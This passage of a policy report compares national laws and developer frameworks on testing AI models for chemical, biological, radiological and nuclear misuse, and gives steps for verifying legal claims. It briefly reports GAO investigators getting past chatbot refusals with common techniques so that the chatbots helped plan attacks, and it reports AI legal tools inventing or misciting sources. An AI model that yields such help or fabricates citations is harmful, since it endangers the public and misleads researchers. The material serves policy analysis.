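Article 32 refers to risks in general and does not mention CBRN weapons. The act's list of "high-impact" uses of AI includes the safe running of nuclear facilities, but this entry concerns AI systems that help operate a power station, not ones that help a user build a bomb.

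A company that ignored CBRN misuse would still be taking a legal risk, especially if its own red-teamers had found that a model gave useful help with a pathogen. But the Korean act has no counterpart to the EU's Recital 110, so it would be harder to argue than in Europe that the company had broken the law.

The act leaves the practical details to a notice from the minister, which can specify how companies must carry out the duty and so could in principle require a particular test. The ministry has also published safety guidelines, but guidelines that named CBRN misuse would only help to interpret Article 32.

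The penalties are small. The minister can order a company to correct a breach, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, the obligation to show the government its results probably matters more than the fine.

The Korean duty belongs at level 3, like SB 53. It is more direct in one respect, because it requires companies to mitigate risk regardless of what they have promised in a framework. But the act sets no maximum level of risk, so a company and the ministry could disagree about how much mitigation is enough.

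### Japan and the United Kingdom test by agreement

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, which took full effect that September. The law mainly promotes AI research and use. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice. It sets no penalties and does not require companies to test their models for CBRN risk.

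The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in February 2024, publishes guides on evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. It works with developers by agreement, as CAISI does in the United States, and cannot order a company to hand over a model. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute on evaluating AI.

Japan also led the work on an international text that names all four CBRN risks, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. The code recommends that developers of advanced AI consider how their systems could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons, and that they use both internal and independent external testing. The same wording in a statute would be among the stronger national rules on the subject. But the code is voluntary, and the G7 countries' agreement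 to it does not make it binding in any of them.

The United Kingdom has more capacity than most countries to test AI models for CBRN risk, but no law requires developers to submit their models for testing. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons among the institute's main concerns. The institute has tested models from several leading developers before release, some jointly with its American counterpart. But it is not a regulator, and it needs the companies' consent to access their models.

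In July 2024 the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It appears not to have introduced a bill to do so. A statute might not change what the institute tests as long as large developers keep cooperating.

Under voluntary testing, a developer that trusts an institute may share an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the results of its own tests, whereas a company compelled to take part has a reason to supply only what the law demands. But an institute that publishes an embarrassing result could lose access to the developer's next model, and it has no legal power to get that access back.

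### Canada, India, Brazil, Vietnam, Taiwan, Singapore and Australia

These seven have taken very different approaches to AI law:

- **Canada:** the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament's session ended.
- **India:** the government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.
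- **Brazil:** the Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.
- **Vietnam:** the National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, to take effect in March 2026.
- **Taiwan:** the legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025 that mainly sets principles and gives tasks to government agencies.
- **Singapore:** the 2024 framework for generative AI is voluntary.
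- **Australia:** the government's December 2025 plan favoured existing laws over new mandatory rules for high-risk AI.

This history does not show whether any of the seven had a binding text that named CBRN weapons by the end of 2026. Vietnam and Taiwan are the most important to check because both have enacted AI laws, and Brazil's bill may have changed in the Chamber. Checking requires the current Vietnamese, Chinese or Portuguese text and any decrees made under it, because a decree could contain a detailed duty that no English summary mentions.

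### Where the countries fall on the six levels

The table leaves out those seven countries, because a level depends on the current wording of the law.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Least that it requires on CBRN risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, TC260-003 | Published in February 2024; not binding by itself | Pay attention to biological and chemical weapons | 1 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since November 2025; recommended, but supports registration | Nothing specific | None |
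| China, Framework 2.0 | Policy guidance | Nothing binding, though it names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 1 |
| China, draft grading standard | Draft published in July 2026 | Nothing yet | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Identify, assess and mitigate the risks of the largest systems, without naming CBRN | 3 |
| Japan, AI law of 2025 | In force | Nothing specific | None |
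| United Kingdom | No law on frontier models | Nothing; the government institute tests by agreement | None |

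## How do legal duties differ from what developers do voluntarily?

The largest AI developers run more CBRN tests, and publish more about the results, than any American law requires. But this is voluntary and they can stop, and several have released models before publishing a safety report. California's SB 53 makes part of this practice a legal duty, because a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. In response, Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law, and kept the practices that go beyond it in voluntary policies.

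### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risk in September 2023. The idea spread at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies that December, leaving eight signatories without one.

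Each signatory promised to set thresholds above which a model's risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would assess that risk. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and tests, so a company can meet them with a lenient framework.

### What the companies promise on CBRN risk

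Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could give significant help with known weapons to people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

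For CB-2, Anthropic compares the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might look like a small step beyond the last, and no release would ever cross the threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped listing in its policy the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It now promises a "Risk Report" every three to six months, covering all its public models and the evidence about what they can do. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

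At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous conversations, special access for vetted users and security measures against theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises to extend these protections to more uses and to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways someone could make a chemical or biological weapon. Reaching either threshold does not stop a release. The policy describes a tougher standard for CB-2, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Under that standard, a developer would have to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model.

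OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also combines biological and chemical risks. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI evaluates its frontier models before release and promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Critical models also require safeguards during development. The framework treats radiological and nuclear risks as research topics and sets no thresholds for them.

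OpenAI decides for itself what "sufficiently" means. The critical blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its passages on safeguards generally don't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide. That seems to describe the text fairly, but a promise to withhold a model until some condition is met is still stronger than anything in Anthropic's current chemical and biological thresholds.

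Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described their approaches in documents from 2025, which they may have revised since. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm. The company tests its models regularly, aiming to identify those approaching the threshold before they reach it. If a model does reach it, an internal governance body must approve a written argument for the model's safety before general release.

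Meta's February 2025 framework set the harshest consequences. Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's chemical or biological attack scenarios, and it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack. The second condition is hard to meet because an attacker can nearly always get some of the same help elsewhere.

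xAI's August 2025 framework set a numerical limit. The company would accept a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, which is almost the same tolerance as in China's refusal test. The limit applies to safeguards, so a very capable model can pass if it refuses often enough. It also says little about a determined attacker, who can rephrase a request and try again.

### Two decisions made under doubt

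In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards it had prepared for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to hacking, saying the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

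In September 2026, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 or CB-2 threshold. That doubt was enough for it to apply the CB-1 safeguards, but for CB-2 it trusted its expert reviewers over the automated scores.

Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold in May, in its words, "to better track the threat model of concern". It published a marked-up copy of the changes, and there is no sign that the new wording changed the result. Still, Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided on the release. SB 53 would have allowed either company to reach the opposite conclusion if its framework did not rule that out and it reported its assessment honestly.

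### Separate documents for the law

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic described it as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI similarly published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which covers the California law and serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

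Both legal documents cover all four CBRN risks, while the thresholds in both voluntary policies cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason and suggest that it may now consider these risks unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm.

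The law seems to have kept radiological and nuclear risks in the companies' official plans, although the companies had left both out of their voluntary thresholds. This has had little visible effect on testing so far, since Anthropic's September system card lists no radiological or nuclear test.

Legal and voluntary documents also use different scales of harm. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. California's legal definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. A nerve agent attack on a railway station could easily meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. A finding of low catastrophic risk in a voluntary report therefore does not necessarily mean that the risk is low under the legal definition.

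### Practice and law on seven points

The table compares the voluntary policies with SB 53 and with the EU code's commitments for companies that sign it.

| Question | Voluntary practice | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the risk? | The developer | The legislature, for all four CBRN risks | The code, for all four |
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can object |
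| Who chooses the test? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from state-of-the-art methods |
| When must it run? | On the developer's own schedule | No set time, but summaries of assessments are due by release | In time for a report due at release |
| What does the public see? | Often a long system card, and Anthropic's Risk Reports | The framework and summaries of assessments | Summaries where necessary |
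| Who can check? | Outsiders whom the developer invites | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
| What follows a failure or a change of policy? | Criticism, and any steps the developer has promised | A penalty for breaking the framework; a published reason for changing it | Possible fines for breaching the AI Act; the AI Office sees the new framework |

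California law defines the risk, but developers still choose the threshold and the test, which largely determine whether a model counts as dangerous. European law leaves developers the same choices but gives a regulator the evidence to dispute them.

Leading companies exceed the minimum set by California's SB 53 mainly in the depth of their tests and publications. A few paragraphs of summary would satisfy the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish scores, human baselines and the weaknesses of their own tests. Anthropic also goes beyond the law by promising to explain in its Risk Reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

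Anthropic (2026) says it has worked with the American and British government institutes and with METR on tests of its models. It also promises that a third party will review, roughly once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. This resembles the audit that Illinois will require from 2028 and has the same main limitation, which is that the reviewer checks procedure and not whether the models are safe. The policy requires a fuller outside review of a Risk Report only when the model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

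The law adds protection for employees. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who would be well placed to notice a missing test. According to Kodama and Chen, California law forbids retaliation against any of them who work in the state and report a breach of the company's legally required framework to the authorities. Internal whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, and the burden of proof shifts to the developer once they make an initial case, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

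Breaching Anthropic's voluntary policy does not necessarily break any law. An employee who reported such a breach would need to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate, or show that the matter also involved a legal violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Employees who report missed CBRN tests could therefore have less legal protection if their company promised those tests only in its voluntary policy.

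### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold once it had put the required safeguards in place. If it could not do so immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until it could.

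The pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund point out that, from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that many readers still took the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

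Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The promise covers only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that crossed the CB-2 threshold but could not automate AI research would not trigger the promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it does not commit to one.

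California's SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to do anything when it made this change. The law's duty to publish and justify a changed framework applied to the compliance document, not to the policy that Anthropic rewrote. Anthropic explained the change publicly and voluntarily, and it promises in the policy to publish revisions and record the differences.

The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a frontier AI framework, since the statute defines the term by a document's content, not its title. Anthropic would reply that the law requires a developer to have a framework, and that it has clearly identified which document is its framework. No court appears to have decided the question.

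If the pledge had instead been in the compliance framework, Anthropic would have had to keep it for as long as it remained in force, and releasing a model without adequate safeguards could have led to a penalty. To drop the pledge, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text with its reasons. The statute does not define a good reason, so it would have been enough to state that competitors had not made the same promise. No official would have had to approve the change, and Anthropic could have released its next model under the weaker terms.

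When Anthropic announced its SB 53 compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly later". This is accurate for commitments in the legal document, in the sense that SB 53 requires a company to explain a retreat from its framework but does not prevent it from retreating.

Other commitments limit Anthropic more than California's law does. It has signed the EU code, which allows it to release a model only after it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable by its own criteria. That is close to the pledge it dropped, though it can revise the criteria. It also still lists the Seoul commitments among those it has made voluntarily, and they include a promise not to deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. Anthropic could reconcile this promise with its new policy by saying that its present thresholds do not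 mark an intolerable risk, but then it is unclear which thresholds do.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

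### How well voluntary practice has held up

Some companies have released models before publishing a safety report, or without one. In March 2025 Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to users about three weeks before it published a model card, Google's name for a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model.

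SB 53 now makes late reports harder to defend, because a large developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model. The law exempts access given mainly for evaluation, so a company could describe an early version as experimental, but that would be hard to argue for a product open to millions of people. A developer also cannot simply say that a model is not a frontier model, because the statute defines the term by the amount of computing used in training. Outsiders often don't know that amount, so they may not be able to tell whether a missing report is a breach.

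After a year under its first policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its own deadline and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

This may well have produced better tests, and Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. But it also shows the weakness of a voluntary commitment, because the company itself found the breach, judged its severity and then relaxed the rule. If a framework under SB 53 contained the same deadline, missing it would be a violation, although the penalty would depend on severity and the attorney general would probably not sue over a three-day delay.

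In its July 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute rated seven AI developers and gave none an overall grade above C+. The grades are only indirect evidence about CBRN testing, because the index covers much more than that and the institute campaigns for stricter rules. But they are consistent with the institute's finding that only one of the seven had published a controlled trial of biological uplift.

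The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in its tests. All four chatbots then gave information that could help someone plan an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released on 18 November 2026. None of the scenarios involved CBRN weapons.

The investigators first met refusals, deleted answers or suspended accounts, but got past them with common techniques. A test that counted only first refusals would have scored those cases as passes. This is a reason to be sceptical of any pass mark based on how often a model refuses, whether xAI or the Chinese authorities set it.

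The result does not show that the companies' CBRN safeguards would fail in the same way, because Anthropic, for one, has built filters specifically for chemical and biological weapons. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) also reports that GAO acknowledged its tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the four products. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests or offered safer responses.

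GAO also said that the information was not new, but that the chatbots had combined it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. SB 53 has an exclusion for public information, but it would probably still cover this kind of help with a CBRN weapon.

### Does the law freeze weak practice?

Critics can argue that a law built on companies' own frameworks makes the industry's existing practices the public standard. Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The California Assembly committee's analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". On this view, the legislature mostly required what the leading companies already did, and let them answer future criticism by saying that they comply. Statutes also change slowly, so a weak standard from 2025 could still apply when models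 are much more dangerous.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that the voluntary practices were not universal and that nobody could enforce them. The law applies to every large frontier developer, including those that never signed the Seoul commitments or have repeatedly published reports late. It lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a company skips a test it promised. It also lets companies improve their tests without waiting for the legislature, which is an advantage when benchmarks become outdated within a year or two.

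SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as easily as strengthen it, so the law does not quite freeze companies' commitments in place. It probably raises standards most at companies that used to do least. For the leaders, its effect depends on which promises they put in the framework, and the penalty gives them a reason to leave the more demanding ones in a voluntary policy. As a result, only part of what these companies say they will do is legally enforceable.

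Anthropic writes in its voluntary policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers themselves, to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is adequate. In a separate policy proposal, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal system, which could include testing for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators.

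A legislature could also take the smaller step of making every public promise about CBRN testing part of the legal framework, whatever document it appears in. That would close the gap between the two sets of documents, but companies might respond by making fewer public promises. A required minimum set of tests would avoid this problem because it would apply regardless of what a company had promised.

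## How can a researcher check that a claimed requirement exists?

A researcher can check most claims about AI testing laws by reading a few lines of official text, as long as it is the right text. The steps go in this order:

1. Write the claim as one sentence with an actor, a verb, an object and a date, such as "Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to test their models for CBRN risk."
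2. Find the official text. News reports, databases and law-firm summaries can help to locate it but cannot replace it.
3. Confirm that the text is the latest version.
4. Confirm its status: proposed, passed, signed, in force or applicable.
5. Find the operative provision, which is the sentence that creates the duty, and note its section number.
6. Compare the verb and object of that sentence with those in the claim.
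7. Look up the definition of each important term, because ordinary words often have special meanings in a statute.
8. Look for a later amendment, a repeal or a court order.
9. Record the citation, the version and the date of the check.

Steps 3 and 8 catch different errors, because a researcher can have the final version of a bill and still miss a later law that replaced it.

For the California claim, the record might read "California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(a), added by chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026", followed by the date of the check. Anyone can then repeat the check and see whether the law has changed.

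### Where to find the official texts

| Jurisdiction | Official source | What it shows about version and status |
|---|---|---|
| California | California Legislative Information | Each dated version of a bill, its history, and the current wording of the codes |
| New York | The State Senate's legislation site | Printed versions of bills; the date of the latest revision of the code, with notes on future effective dates |
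| Illinois | The General Assembly's site | A bill's progress and its Public Act number; the acts that created or changed each section of the compiled statutes |
| United States: bills and statutes | Congress.gov; the US Code, from the House's Office of the Law Revision Counsel | Versions of a bill, actions on it and whether it became law; how recent the Code's text is |
| United States: orders and rules | Federal Register; Electronic Code of Federal Regulations | Dates of publication and effect, and later orders that revoke earlier ones; the rules now in force |
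| European Union | EUR-Lex | Whether an act is in force, what has amended it, and dated consolidated versions |
| China | National Database of Laws and Regulations; the CAC's site for its measures; the Standardization Administration's public system for standards | Whether a law is in force; whether a standard is current, upcoming or withdrawn |
| South Korea | Korean Law Information Center | Dates of promulgation and entry into force, earlier versions and related decrees |
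| Japan | e-Gov law search | The text in force on a given date |
| United Kingdom | The National Archives' legislation site | Original and revised texts, with warnings about changes that editors have not yet made |

The equivalents elsewhere are Canada's Justice Laws Website, India Code, the Brazilian presidency's legislation portal, Vietnam's national database of legal documents, Taiwan's Laws and Regulations Database, Singapore Statutes Online and Australia's Federal Register of Legislation.

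EUR-Lex's consolidated versions merge an act with its amendments for convenience, but only the texts in the Official Journal are authentic. Any consolidated version of the AI Act dated before the July 2026 amendments is out of date.

California reuses bill numbers, so "SB 53" needs a year. *Legislative Research*, a page from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists an SB 53 in nine legislative sessions. The 2021 bill concerned unsolicited images, and the 2023 bill concerned firearms.

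Private copies of a statute can be easier to read than official ones, and some record their source. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the official source, the version date and the access date, 22 December 2025. The page is marked "Up to date", but a copy from 2025 cannot show any change the legislature made in 2026.

Official databases often do not show that a judge has blocked a law, because a court order does not change the statute's text. A researcher therefore also has to search court records and the attorney general's announcements. This is particularly important for American state AI laws, since the Justice Department has a task force for challenging them.

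### California: did the legislature write "test"?

In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a bill summary from the news site CalMatters, Johnson wrote that SB 53 "requires AI makers to test AI models" for their ability to enable harms such as biological attacks. The summary might have described an earlier version of the bill. There were ten versions: one as introduced, seven with amendments, one as passed and one as "chaptered", California's term for a bill that has become law and received a chapter number.

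The numbers in Johnson's summary show which version of the bill it describes. The 8 July text covered risks to more than 100 people and set no minimum revenue, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee proposed a minimum of $100 million. By 5 September the figures had changed to more than 50 people and $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis. Johnson gave 50 people and $500 million, and wrote that it was unclear whether the governor would support the bill. The summary therefore describes the September wording, shortly before the governor signed it.

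AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the chaptered text in full. In that text, the letters "test" appear only in "testimony", in a finding about legislative hearings. The July text required developers to describe their "testing procedures", which may be where the word came from, but it did not itself order developers to run any tests, so an old draft does not explain the error.

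Other summaries of SB 53 used different verbs:

| Source | What SB 53 makes large developers do |
|---|---|
| Johnson | "test" models |
| AGORA's summary | "implement and publish" frameworks and "assess" risks |
| Senate floor analysis | "publish" frameworks and "disclose" information |
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | "explain whether and how they assess" risks |
| Chaptered text, section 22757.12(a) | "write, implement, comply with" and "publish" a framework |

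The floor analysis comes from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly committee's use of the word "whether" fits the narrower reading of the law, under which a developer need not assess anything, better than it fits the enacted definition of a framework. Courts can use official summaries to help interpret an unclear passage, but the summaries do not override the statute.

Johnson would have been accurate to say that SB 53 requires large developers to follow a published plan for assessing catastrophic risk, which may include tests.

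Johnson also wrote that only companies making at least $500 million a year must comply, but smaller frontier developers have some duties too. A reader could have started the check in CalMatters' own bill tracker, where the page *SB 53* (2025) shows the bill's final status and the date of its latest version.

### New York: two laws with the same name and number

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes a law that prohibits deploying models that pose risks of critical harm. The page reproduces the bill's text and lists it as enacted on 19 December 2025. The entry is correct for the version that Governor Hochul signed, but New York later replaced that version with one that has no such ban.

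A researcher cannot tell from the section number which version a source is citing, because both are article 44-B of the General Business Law and begin at section 1420. For example, section 1421(2) of the old version bans deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the same section of the new version requires developers to review their frameworks every year and publish any important changes.

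The old text also gives a misleading effective date, the ninetieth day after becoming law, which would have been 19 March 2026. A reader who relied on it would think that New York had banned risky releases since then.

Following the original bill number would not have helped. BillTrack50 (2025), another tracking service, lists the governor's approval memo of 19 December as the last action on the bill, which is probably accurate because the legislature made the change through a separate bill. Official sources can mislead in the same way. The New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) identifies the act by its original bill numbers, which lead to the old text.

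At the time, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted the approval message in which the governor said she had agreed "certain clarifications" with the legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that governors use chapter amendments to negotiate changes with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsor, from technical adjustments to more substantial ones. In New York, an approval message that mentions an agreement is therefore a reason to look for another bill that amends the first.

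That bill is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the first article 44-B and adds a new one. It identifies the repealed law by its old bill numbers rather than a chapter number. The *2025 end of session report*, a list of that year's legislation, gives the original act as chapter 699 of 2025, but a search for "chapter 699" would not find the passage that repeals it. Searching for the article number, the act's title and both bill numbers is safer.

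The quickest check is to read the state's online code. The New York State Senate's page for article 44-B lists 3 April 2026 as the most recent revision and includes a note with the 2027 effective date. According to AGORA, its own copy is unofficial and a second editor has not yet reviewed its summary.

### Congress: announced in September, introduced in November

MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November. But Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, dated the introduction to 18 September, and New Jersey 101.5 reported that Gottheimer had "introduced" the bill that day.

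A House member introduces a bill by formally submitting it, after which it receives a number and goes to committee. Presenting a plan to reporters is not enough, although in everyday English that might be called introducing it. The American AI Security Act went 53 days after its announcement without being introduced. Gottheimer announced a second bill, the China FIREWALL Act, on the same day and introduced it on 1 October, so bills announced together can have different introduction dates.

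The bill had no legal force on either date, but the mistake affects which text to cite. Sponsors can change a proposal after announcing it and before introducing it, so a summary from September may not match the bill that the House received in November. MeriTalk is also a news site, so a careful researcher would confirm the date it reports in the list of actions on Congress.gov.

### Other common errors

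Researchers can mistake a draft or bill for a law, since even drafts can look official. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a June proposal, includes the standard statement that Obernolte "introduced the following bill", but it also has "DISCUSSION DRAFT" at the top and blanks for the bill number and committee. FedScoop reported that the sponsors said they wanted comments before formally introducing it. Even an official page may omit a bill's status. For example, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* refers readers to Congress.gov instead.

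A researcher can check whether the quoted text comes from a finding or recital, since neither creates a legal duty. One of SB 53's findings is that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required", which looks like a legal duty when quoted alone. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which names CBRN risks, can be misread in the same way.

A definition creates a duty only when an operative provision uses the defined term. In New York's first RAISE Act, the words about a "testing procedure" were in the definition of a safety and security protocol. They had legal effect only because section 1421 required developers to implement such a protocol.

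A researcher who relies on the name of the issuing body can mistake guidance for regulation, because an agency such as NIST can publish both voluntary guidance and documents that other rules make compulsory. The researcher needs to find the statute or rule that makes the document binding. Statutes can also contain advice, such as SB 53's encouragement to match industry best practice.

A duty to "assess" a risk does not necessarily require testing the model. The same is true of duties to "evaluate", "review" or "verify". The object of the verb also matters, because it may be the model or only the developer's compliance.

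A researcher may cite an order that has since been revoked. The text of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is still online, and it doesn't mention that Trump revoked it. National security directives can change with less notice. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump replaced a Biden-era AI directive with a new memorandum that month. Some measures last only days, so an article from mid-June 2026 may describe export controls on Anthropic's models that no longer apply.

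A researcher can check a provision in its original language, because a translation may obscure whether it is binding. In Chinese standards, for example, 应 marks a requirement and 宜 marks a recommendation, and a translator who used "should" for both would erase the difference. Korea and Japan publish English versions of many laws, but only the originals have legal force, and the translations may lag behind amendments. The European Union is an exception, because its regulations are equally authentic in all 24 official languages. If the English wording of the AI Act is unclear, the French or German text is also evidence of what it means.

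### How far to trust summaries written by AI

AI tools can make any of these errors, and they can also invent a source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4, on just over 200 questions about American law. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The commercial tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, although they looked up legal documents before responding. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated in 43%.

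If a summary made 30 separate claims about AI laws with an error rate of 17%, about five would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the researchers asked about many areas of law and ran their tests in 2024, and AI tools have improved since then.

In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared ChatGPT and three specialised tools with lawyers on about 200 legal research questions. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers averaged 69%. These scores also cover source quality and the usefulness of the answer, so they cannot be converted into hallucination rates, but they show that a human-written summary is not automatically safer. Neither study tested models from 2026, so neither gives an error rate for the tools now in use.

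A search for an invented law will usually find nothing, but it is harder to notice when a real source does not support the claim. For example, an AI summary might cite section 22757.12 for a duty to test. The citation would give the right section of the right law, with a working link, but that section does not impose the duty. Errors are also likely with New York's RAISE Act, because many articles about its first version are still online.

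The wording of a question also affects the answer. Some questions in the study by Magesh and colleagues contained false premises, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. One tool's answer repeated the premise and gave a made-up explanation. "Which section of SB 53 requires biological testing?" can lead to the same error because it assumes the requirement exists. It is better to ask what the section requires, have the tool quote the full sentence, including its verb, and then look for that sentence in the official text. The researcher should discard the claim if the sentence is not there. Even if it is, the remaining steps still apply, because an accurate quotation may come from a law that has since been replaced.

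### How to support a claim that no requirement exists

A researcher can prove that a requirement exists by citing one provision, but a claim that none exists depends on what the researcher searched, so it should be narrow. "The United States has no CBRN testing law" is too vague, because it could refer to federal or state law, to private developers or government agencies, and to tests or assessments. A researcher can check the narrower claim that no federal statute or published regulation requires private developers to test AI models for CBRN risk.

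For that claim, a researcher would need to search at least:

- the US Code, and recent public laws that editors may not yet have added to it, including the defence authorization acts and any intelligence acts attached to them;
- the Code of Federal Regulations, and recent final rules in the Federal Register;
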